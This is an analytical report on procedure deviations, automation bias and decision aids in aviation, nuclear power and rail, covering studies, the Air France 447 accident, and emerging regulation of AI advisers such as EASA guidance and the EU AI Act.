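The railway evidence is older and thinner. In a 1998 study of British shunters, the psychologist Rebecca Lawton found that they broke rules mostly to get the work done, often because the forbidden way was quicker or they were short of time. In related work with James Reason, she described a rule that forbade shunters to stand between wagons as the wagons came together. Some couplings were too short to connect except in the moment when the wagons met and squeezed the buffers. To couple those wagons, shunters had to break the rule and stand between them, which could kill them.

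British trains pass a red signal without authority a few hundred times a year, mostly through error. Researchers at the University of Huddersfield have used signalling data to estimate how often trains approach red signals, and so how many opportunities there are for this error. Two incidents at a signal are more worrying if trains rarely approach it at red, because the rate per approach is higher.

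Marie Langer and Graham Braithwaite of Cranfield University adapted LOSA for a British aircraft maintenance facility. *Mining Maintenance Data* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers recorded errors, largely departures from procedure, in 86% of observations. Most of these errors had no consequences, but 34% of observations included errors that led to an undesired state. One such state was that mechanics had certified work without completing every checklist item. That is itself a departure from procedure, so departures and undesired states are partly linked by definition.

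Maintenance errors can also take effect long after the observer has gone. In 2003 a large access door came off a Boeing 777 after takeoff from Gatwick and damaged the cabin windows, the fuselage and the fin. Investigators thought it likely that only one of the door's 13 catches had been fastened, because of a departure from procedure during a routine check. That departure may have been common. Nine people carried out 11 walk-around inspections between the check and the accident, and none noticed the unfastened catches.

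Interviews can reveal departures that nobody observes. For *The realities of procedure deviance*, Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 26 workers at a chemical plant how often they departed from procedures, and asked 13 administrators at the same company how often they thought workers did. On average, the workers said 30.8% of the time and the administrators said 19.8%. Answers in both groups ranged from 0 to 90%, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The three administrators who relied on internal error reports, which mostly miss departures that cause no trouble, gave an average of only 5%.

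Almost half of the workers said they departed from the procedure more often on frequent tasks, because they knew them well. One worker had to inspect the bottom of a railcar, open all the hatches there, and then climb up to do the top. He said he finished the bottom work in his own order before climbing. Five workers said they followed the procedure more carefully when a task was dangerous.

Mendoza and colleagues also cite an international survey of operators in which departures were associated with incidents and near misses. This evidence has the same weakness as the LOSA averages. People with more hazardous jobs may have more departures and more incidents, and people who are frank about their departures may also be frank about their near misses.

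### Normalisation of deviance

The drift that Dekker describes, in which a successful departure becomes the new normal, is known as the normalisation of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return seemed to support that judgement, and damage they had first seen as a warning came to seem normal. Vaughan stressed that the engineers believed they were following the rules, so deviance can become normal without anyone being reckless.

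The belief that a departure from procedure is safe is hard to resist because experience seems to support it. Suppose the departure raises the chance of an accident from one in a million flights to one in 100,000. A pilot who departs from the procedure on every one of 15,000 flights in a career still has about an 86% chance of retiring without an accident, compared with 98.5% for a colleague who never does. Neither pilot can detect this tenfold difference in risk from personal experience, and most of the people they talk to will also have had no accident.

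Blajev and Curtis also see normalised deviance in unstable approaches, which nearly always end in a normal landing. The workers at Tokaimura also relied on earlier batches that had caused no chain reaction. But after an accident it is easy to call any local habit normalised deviance, and many habits that differ from the written procedure are harmless, or better than it. The concept helps explain why people stop noticing a risk, but it can't be used to tell which habits are risky.

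### Telling harmful departures from harmless ones

In *Performance Analysis Technique*, Ashraf, Jei and colleagues suggest looking at what each step is for. They studied videos of workers flushing out a column on a simulated oil platform, and recorded whether workers skipped steps, changed the order or carried them out differently. Workers closed two valves in the wrong order, opened another quickly instead of slowly, and were not seen emptying the bucket of drained fluid into the proper tank. All three runs ended without an incident.

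The researchers then linked each step to the purposes it serves, from isolating the column to keeping the whole system safe. The order of the two valves may not matter for isolating the column, but opening a vent quickly might matter a great deal if there is still pressure behind it. An engineer can assess whether a departure would defeat a step's purpose before anyone gets hurt, but the answer depends on having understood every reason for the step. Checking that answer at the plant would take many more than three runs.

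Where recorders cover every flight, analysts can compare departures from procedure with outcomes. An airline that makes 200,000 landings a year would have about 8,000 unstable approaches at the usual rate, and perhaps 800 of those would end in poor landings. The airline could compare its unstable approaches with stable ones on the same runways in similar weather to find out which limits predict a poor landing when they are exceeded and which only produce violations.

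Skipped checks are harder to study. Skipping the flaps item has no visible effect if the flaps are already set, so observers could watch thousands of such flights without seeing any harm. The omission is dangerous on the rare flight when the pilots have also forgotten to set the flaps. Researchers therefore need to know how often each check finds a problem, which observers could record.

Researchers would ideally follow the same pilots over many flights and compare the flights with and without a departure, to separate its effect from the habits of the pilots who make it. They can't do this with LOSA, which keeps pilots anonymous so that they are willing to be watched. An airline could instead introduce a revised procedure in one fleet after another, in random order, and compare errors and undesired aircraft states before and after each change.

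Observers should also record departures that help. The captain of Flight 1549 started the auxiliary power unit long before the checklist called for it. LOSA has no obvious category for a deliberate departure that makes a flight safer.

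## Do decision aids improve diagnosis when they can be wrong?

The captain of Flight 1549 knew that his engines had failed, but two stuck gauges misled most of the Halden crews in the harder loss-of-feedwater scenario. A decision aid, meaning any system that offers a diagnosis or a course of action to the person who decides, might have shown the crews that those gauges did not match the other readings. But an aid that relied on the same two gauges might have reinforced the crews' mistake.

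### What each kind of aid leaves to the person

Some aids only display evidence. A screen might plot the levels in all the steam generators over time, or move the most urgent alarms to the top. The operator still has to notice that one line is suspiciously flat and know the plant well enough to explain it. Knowing what the screen leaves out also helps.

A computerised procedure tracks which step the crew is on and compares readings with what that step requires. This saves searching for pages, but the crew still has to notice when the procedure doesn't suit the event and understand what each step is for.

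Other aids propose a diagnosis or a decision, such as a leaking tube or an airport to divert to. To check the proposal, the user needs independent evidence and much the same knowledge as they would need to diagnose the fault unaided. The user also has to watch for faults the aid misses, for which there is no proposal to check.

An autopilot, or a system that sets routes for trains, acts by itself. The person supervising it has to notice when it stops or does the wrong thing, know what it was doing, and take over at once, perhaps after hours with little to do.

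### Missed events and wrong advice

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied whether people with a decision aid notice less than people without one. They published their best-known experiment in 1999. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

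Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it was silent, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screens. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it detected about 81% of events when it detected 94%.

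Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. People may fail to check, check but discount what they find, or look straight at a gauge without taking in the reading.

The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it, although Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described the results as cause for alarm about cockpit design. The aid helped students on the 88 events where it worked and hurt them on the other 12. On these figures, it would have stopped helping overall if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming students still relied on it just as much. That calculation counts every event equally, but in a cockpit one missed warning can matter more than dozens of routine button presses.

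Mosier, Skitka and Heers looked for the same errors among professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there, so interviews may be an unreliable way to investigate such errors.

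Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. In the nuclear crews that Roth and her colleagues studied, however, a second person often supplied the better explanation. A likely reason for the difference is that the nuclear operators were looking at different parts of the problem, while two people who rely on the same aid can easily make the same mistake.

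### Are professionals less easily misled?

Students who take part for course credit have little reason to check an aid carefully, so people doing their own jobs may check it better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support for this. Nine of the studies in the survey found automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts a task unlike their real one. All four that found no bias had experts doing work from their own field. Where experts on realistic tasks did show a bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

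However, expertise does not fully protect people from wrong suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

A decision aid can improve diagnosis overall even if it regularly misleads people. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. At those rates, clinicians would make about 128 mistakes in 1,000 scans without the AI and 36 with it, including perhaps 17 because the AI misled them.

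Average accuracy is less reassuring in a control room or a cockpit, because an aid may be right on thousands of ordinary days and wrong in the rare emergency when a sensor has failed and the crew most needs help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

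### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the airspeed readings became wrong. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs what the pilots saw and did.

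The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust. The flight control computers also switched to a mode without their normal protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled within about a minute. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

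The computers had disconnected the automation because the speed measurements disagreed, but no message on the screen gave this reason. Instead, the screen showed a rapidly changing list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The list included a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, was also misleading. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and just before the main stall warning they returned in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them, and that their return made them seem trustworthy. But the bars cannot explain how the climb began, because he had already pulled the nose up.

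The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. Crews in earlier incidents had often taken such warnings for false alarms. The warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it. It was stopping and starting when the captain returned to the cockpit, which made it harder for him to see that the aircraft had stalled.

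The crew may have trusted bars they should have ignored, and they apparently disbelieved a correct warning. Teaching pilots to trust automation less would address only the first problem.

The crew needed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the flight directors and control the aircraft by its pitch and thrust. Both co-pilots said within about ten seconds that something was wrong with the speeds, but neither called for the procedure. BEA gives several likely reasons. Nothing on the screen pointed to the procedure. In a training session a few months earlier, the fault had appeared without the long list of messages, and the co-pilots had never practised handling it at high altitude. Pilots were also meant to carry out a short emergency manoeuvre from memory if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, but they associated this with being close to the ground. Crews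 on other flights who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had not carried out the manoeuvre either.

BEA concluded that the industry had assumed crews would keep control and diagnose the fault quickly enough to find the right entry in the "dictionary of procedures". Procedures at American nuclear plants relied on a similar assumption before Three Mile Island. The pilots of Flight 447 had even noticed the right symptom. A message reading "airspeed unreliable", with the name of the procedure, would have shown them which procedure to use, although they would still have had to fly the aircraft by hand while following it.

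### Advice for pilots and controllers

In a 2001 experiment, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder directly compared showing pilots what is happening with telling them what to do. Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the icing problem, and nine had a display of the actions to take. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong displays did more harm when they showed actions than when they showed the problem.

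In a related comparison, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots had to choose an airport to divert to. One version of the system recommended up to three airports once an emergency had begun. Another marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight, but made no recommendations. A third did both, and a fourth had no AI.

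Pilots with the continuous hints thought more about matters the system did not cover. Those who had both hints and recommendations decided faster. The researchers' explanation is that pilots who have been following conditions at the nearby airports can test a recommendation against what they already know, whereas a recommendation that first appears in an emergency encourages them to start from the answer and look for reasons to accept it. The study is more useful than most because the pilots and the task were realistic. But the gains it emphasises are in reasoning and speed, and 32 pilots are too few to show how often each version would let a serious error through.

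Air traffic controllers receive less advice that could mislead them. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers' current tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but do not suggest what to do. The researchers adapted the basic course for British trainee controllers so that AI agents could take it. They tried it on two experimental agents, one that followed rules drawn from interviews with experts and one that used optimisation to plan routes.

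Each agent controls traffic in three half-hour simulations that its developers have not seen. Instructors grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and a certified assessor decides whether it passes. The course for agents leaves out radio communication and human factors. To check whether instructors agree with one another, the researchers had at least seven of them grade each of 19 recordings of human trainees and agents.

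This is a much better test of an agent's competence than a simplified puzzle, but the agent controls the traffic alone. An agent that passed could still be a poor adviser if a human controller couldn't tell its occasional bad instruction from its many good ones.

### Signallers and automatic route setting

Some British railway signallers have worked for decades with Automatic Route Setting, which automatically sets signals and points for each train using the timetable. The signaller steps in when the plan no longer works. Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson compared Automatic Route Setting in a simulator with simpler automation and with signallers setting every route themselves. The more automation signallers had, the less workload they reported, even during disruption. Their performance varied least with the full system.

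Despite these benefits, ten signallers interviewed about using the system generally had a poor understanding of how it made decisions and found those decisions hard to predict, though they had mostly found ways to cope. A signaller who cannot predict what the system will do may intervene unnecessarily, or discover only afterwards that it has sent a slow freight train ahead of a late express.

AI could make this harder, because it can change the plan in ways controllers wouldn't expect from the timetable. Deutsche Bahn, for example, has introduced AI on some suburban networks to suggest to controllers how to run trains after a delay. The minutes saved are easy to count, but a trial should also count how often controllers accept bad suggestions, and how often they reject good ones because they can't see the reason for them.

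### Computerised procedures

Nuclear researchers have tested computerised procedures with licensed operators. NRC's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* describes a trial with eight crews of two at a scaled-down plant in North Carolina. Each crew dealt with a small loss of coolant and a ruptured steam generator tube, using paper procedures for one and COPMA-II for the other. The system, developed at Halden, showed the steps on a screen, kept the crew's place in several procedures at once and monitored selected readings, but it did not propose a diagnosis.

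In the accidents, crews made about half as many errors with COPMA-II as with paper, although the difference was statistically significant only for the loss of coolant. But they took longer to start responding, an average of 297 seconds compared with 209 with paper. They had practised with COPMA-II for only an hour, so some of the delay might disappear with experience.

The result on errors is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers counted any deviation from the best sequence of steps as an error, including leaving the current step to look ahead. Several operators said that COPMA-II did not let them do this, so the system may have reduced "errors" partly by stopping crews from reading ahead. Reading ahead can waste time, but it can also show a crew that the procedure is about to send it the wrong way. In the study by Roth and her colleagues, one crew got out of its loop between two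 procedures by thinking ahead.

A harder test would feed the computer a false reading. With a paper procedure, the operator reads the gauge and might doubt it, but a system that reads the gauge itself and marks the step as satisfied removes that opportunity.

### AI in the control room

The newest comparable experiment with AI used a simulated chemical plant, and most participants were students. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people into four groups. The first had ordinary alarms and the second had prioritised alarms. The third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI aid as well. The AI detected faults early, explained what they could lead to and gave a short set of recovery steps adapted to the situation.

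In the two simpler faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with only on-screen procedures. In the hardest fault, a cooling problem set off a flood of alarms and put the reactor in danger of overheating. The AI made no significant difference to the error rate in that fault, but with about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Prioritising the alarms, a much simpler measure, did reduce errors during the flood, although the researchers made dozens of comparisons and a few would look significant by chance.

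The experiment compares different levels of support and does not compare correct advice with incorrect advice. It therefore shows how much a working aid can speed people up, but not what licensed operators would do with a wrong diagnosis presented with confidence.

In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that carries out procedure steps itself. The software contains a map of the control screens, matches each written instruction to the right buttons and clicks them. The researchers demonstrated it on a full simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor plant, with six graduate students and short tasks of four to seven steps, and report large time savings.

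In the simulator studies, however, crews seldom got into trouble because they carried out steps too slowly. In the loop that Roth and her colleagues describe, software that carried out each step faithfully would have repeated the loop faster. The stronger argument for such software is that automating the routine steps could free crews to look for whatever doesn't fit. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since students with the aid in Skitka's experiment did no better at the joystick task and did not find the work any easier.

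### Remedies

A remedy should make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more good advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests must measure both effects together, since a person who overruled everything would catch every error. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people accepted more wrong advice when their trust in the AI was high, and rejected the most good advice when it was low.

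People over-rely on an aid less when they are asked for their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's, according to the earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues review. People dislike answering first, partly because they get no help while they are thinking. Almost all these experiments used laypeople and simple tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public identify an aircraft before they see advice, which may be right or wrong and may come from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers can therefore see when someone abandons a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. But everyone answers first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helps.

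In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) recommends that people do their own analysis first and then ask the AI what they missed. He argues that engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards spend most of their effort checking the list and too little looking for what it omits. This is a good theoretical reason to work in that order, but he did not run an experiment, and his figures for the size of the effect are estimates. The method also needs time. It would suit a maintenance fault or a slow leak, but a crew that has lost its airspeed readings has to stabilise the aircraft before it diagnoses anything.

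Explanations do not reliably protect people from a decision aid's errors, because a good explanation can make bad advice more convincing. In one study cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

Giving users reasons against the advice appears to work better. *Adjust for Trust* tested an assistant that gave reasons against its own answer when the user's trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% in tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The typical reduction was smaller, but this is one of the few measured effects that include professionals.

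Removing the recommendation altogether may go too far. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), medical staff made decisions about simulated trauma patients, and three of every twelve AI recommendations were deliberately wrong. The staff were still more likely to decide correctly with information and recommendations than with no AI support. But the wrong recommendations concerned borderline cases, where even a good doctor might have decided differently. In Sarter and Schroeder's study, pilots flying in icing conditions with an inaccurate display did worse than pilots with no display.

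An aid can also decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues report that showing the AI's confidence has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it, but only if the confidence matches how often the AI is right. In a 2022 experiment with wildlife photographs, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues found that people did better when they knew the AI had left the decision to them but did not see its prediction. On Flight 447, the flight director withdrew its guidance only briefly. BEA questioned whether its bars should have reappeared automatically, given that the autopilot stayed off until a pilot re-engaged it. An aid that withdraws should show why, since the reason may be the best clue the crew has.

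Practice with wrong advice looks promising for the three industries because their crews already train in simulators and the practice takes no time during an emergency. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who managed a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Warnings alone have had mixed results. Skitka and colleagues found that people trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions. Reminding people of their responsibility did not help in a hiring study that BrainFacts describes, and imposed accountability had not helped Mosier and colleagues' pilots either.

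These experiments used different people and tasks, so their results can't support an exact ranking. For a cockpit or a control room, the best-supported combination is an aid that shows the evidence for and against its advice, and a crew that has practised with the aid when its advice was wrong. Where there is time, crew members should also commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's advice.

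A missed alarm is harder to deal with than wrong advice, because there is no advice to question. The training that made people follow fewer wrong instructions did not reduce the number of events they missed. A more direct solution is for someone to check the basic readings regularly, even when the aid has raised no alarm, as EDF's crews do when they reassess the state of the plant. In Skitka's experiment, the students without an aid almost never missed those six events, probably because they had to keep looking at the gauges.

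## What aviation, nuclear power and rail require before AI may advise operators

Regulators in all three industries are still working out what to require of AI advisers. They could require crews to practise with wrong advice from an aid before relying on it, but as of December 2026 most of what they have published about AI is guidance, draft rules and questions for applicants. Until that changes, an AI adviser has to satisfy general safety rules, most of which predate it.

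### Aviation

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels by how it divides the work with a person. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person who decides. Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions themselves while a person oversees them, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention while they operate.

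Suppose a flight has to divert. A Level 1 system might compare the nearby airports for the crew. A Level 2 system might enter the new route in the flight computer, where the pilots could cancel it. A Level 3 system might fly to the airport and land with nobody at the controls.

Human factors requirements increase with the AI level. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper, which is guidance, not law, a system that advises has to give users the explanations they need in a form they can use at the time. The paper divides Level 2 into cooperation, where the system does a task the person assigns, and collaboration, where the two work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go. Collaboration requires a shared picture of the situation, so the system has to communicate its assessment. EASA's (2026) June draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be elsewhere or absent, so the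 designer can no longer count on anyone in the cockpit to notice an error.

A system at a low level can still pose a high risk. A Level 1 adviser that names the wrong engine as the failed one could do far more damage than a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. It also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. The question is worth asking because the industry had assumed that crews would quickly diagnose a loss of airspeed readings, and the crew of Flight 447 did not.

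None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general standards to particular areas, such as aircrew and air traffic control.

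Developers are already building AI to advise cockpit crews. EASA shortlisted ten systems from 50 entries for a competition at its September conference, though selection does not amount to approval to fly. One of the ten, FOR-DEC AI, helps a crew organise information, compare options and see what is uncertain. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, promises that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

### Nuclear power

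Most American reactors now have AI at the plant, but it doesn't operate the controls. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that vendors have offered AI to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors this year and that most have accepted. Staff use it to search documents, prepare paperwork for the regulator and look up how similar problems were solved before. One assistant, NIVA, went on general release in August after a trial at plants run by Constellation Energy. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists the industry's bodies for operating standards and research among those that helped develop it. NIVA and its main competitor, made by Nuclearn, give their output to humans and are not used in plant operations.

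The separation does more to protect the valves than to protect engineers' decisions. An engineer who asks how the plant dealt with a vibrating pump last time might get three of the four relevant reports and see no sign that the fourth, which might explain the vibration, is missing. This is the same kind of error as a missed alarm, but the risk is much smaller than that of a bad diagnosis during an emergency because the engineer usually has time to ask a colleague.

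Research is moving closer to automated reactor control. Engineers at Purdue University have adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically (Patel, 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*), although automatic control need not involve AI. Microsoft's partnership with the US energy department does involve AI, and aims to automate reactor control as well as reduce licensing paperwork, according to Larson (2026) in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*.

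The American regulator, the NRC, set out its own scale in a 2023 strategic plan. It runs from machines that assist human decisions to machines that decide without human intervention, and the document assistants belong at the bottom. In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper of principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper focuses mainly on how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed. It advises developers to start from established nuclear engineering principles, but it doesn't give plant managers a specific threshold for approval.

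Under British regulation, the plant's operator makes the case that a system is safe. The regulator has been building up the knowledge to judge such cases, and its website includes a study by the consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which is part of a wider route map for AI in civil nuclear power. The French regulator did not take part in the joint principles. A general safety order of 2012 requires activities important for safety at French plants to be checked by someone other than the person who carried them out. A plant that used AI for such an activity would have to decide who counts as that second person, and whether someone who reads the AI's answer before checking the work is independent enough.

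### Rail

European rail law mostly treats an AI adviser like any other change to the railway. A company that makes a significant change has to follow a common method of risk assessment, on which the EU Agency for Railways gives guidance. The company lists the hazards and shows that it has controlled each one by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk. An independent body then assesses the work. Britain kept the method when it left the EU, and RSSB publishes guidance on using it.

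The first two routes are easier, but they are of little use for a new kind of AI, which has no established code of practice and few predecessors, so the risk has to be estimated. How hard this is depends on what protects the trains from bad advice. If an AI gives a signaller a bad suggestion about which train should go first, passengers are late, but equipment called the interlocking still prevents signals and points from being set for conflicting routes. An AI that told a driver the line was clear would have no such protection.

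The International Union of Railways has sponsored a study of how to use AI safely on railways. In the design described in CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, a neural network processes camera images and provisionally classifies the track ahead as clear. A conventional program then checks that result against fixed rules, for instance that the rails are parallel and the right distance apart. CLEARSY argues that safety depends only on the checker, so nobody has to justify how the network works inside. This holds only for what the checker can check, and those two rules would not detect a person standing between the rails.

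### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI passed in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Another article requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.

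These requirements do not apply directly to a cockpit adviser, because the Act leaves aviation and rail to their own regulators, who have to take Article 14 and its neighbouring requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. The Act does apply directly to safety components in the supply of electricity. An aid that advised reactor operators in an emergency would probably count as one, but a tool for searching old maintenance reports probably would not. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports that the European Commission was still consulting in June on guidance about which tools count.

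The amending regulation that postponed the dates took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, days before most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the systems that the Act covers directly.

| AI used as a safety component in | How Article 14 applies | From |
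|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under general safety law, such as lifts | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through additions to machinery law | Due by August 2028 |
| Aircraft and air traffic control | Through EASA's rules | No date in the Act |
| Trains and signalling | Through EU rail law | No date in the Act |

So in December 2026 nobody yet has to comply with Article 14. The machinery row is also new. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two trade union officials, object that the revision took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors or the training data.

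### Why neural networks are hard to demonstrate safe

To show that critical software is safe, engineers usually write down what it must do, trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, and test those lines. Running the software until it had proved itself would take too long. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in a thousand runs, so by the same reasoning it would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to show that the software meets this limit.

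Marsden and Steyer (2025), in *AI and safety management*, conclude that the traditional ways of assuring software don't apply to neural networks, for three reasons. The first is that the networks are opaque. If a network has learned that a gauge that stays flat while the others fall has probably stuck, that knowledge is spread over millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training, not written in a line of code. The second is that a network can respond differently to the same input. The third is that it can go on learning from new data, in which case the system in service is no longer the one that somebody approved.

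The last two seem more manageable. A manufacturer can freeze the network before approval and often make it give the same output for the same input. But the network remains opaque, and an engineer still can't infer from a thousand correct answers what it will do with a slightly different case.

Regulators therefore ask for other evidence. EASA wants the applicant to declare the system's intended operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, test the system with abnormal and borderline cases, and monitor it for deterioration in service. For an aid that advises on icing, the declared conditions might be one type of aircraft, a range of altitudes and working airspeed probes. But some emergencies begin when one of these conditions stops holding. An aid approved for use with working probes needs a reliable way to detect that they have frozen. Otherwise, it could keep giving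 advice outside the conditions for which it was approved.

The evidence is also much easier to gather when a failure would have smaller consequences. If an aid could safely be wrong once in 100,000 hours, 300,000 hours without an error would be enough, and a hundred simulators running day and night could complete them in about four months. This gives an applicant a strong reason to describe the aid as only advisory and argue that the pilot would catch its mistakes. Much of the safety argument then depends on the pilot's ability to catch them, which nobody has tested.

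EASA's position is that a tool used inside an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This has the same weak point, because it is reasonable when an engineer recalculates the result but much less so when the engineer only reads the tool's answer and finds it plausible.

### Staged release in Utah

Another way to make up for missing evidence is to collect it during use, starting with close supervision and relaxing it in steps. In medicine, for example, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in autumn 2026 in which an AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month or more (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

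The company has tightly limited the system's use. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system treats only adults, excludes severe acne, offers only topical treatments such as creams, and chooses only from preapproved treatment plans. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample once a week.

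The stages are well suited to finding common errors but not rare ones. If the AI chose badly for one patient in 25, the physician would probably see about four cases in the first stage. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance in a group of 500, so it would most likely appear only after the physicians had switched to reviewing samples.

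Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. This is stronger evidence that the recommendations are sound if the clinicians decided before seeing them. Utah would learn more from the first stage if physicians wrote their own prescriptions for some patients before looking at the AI's, and if moving to the next stage depended on the error rate as well as the number of patients.

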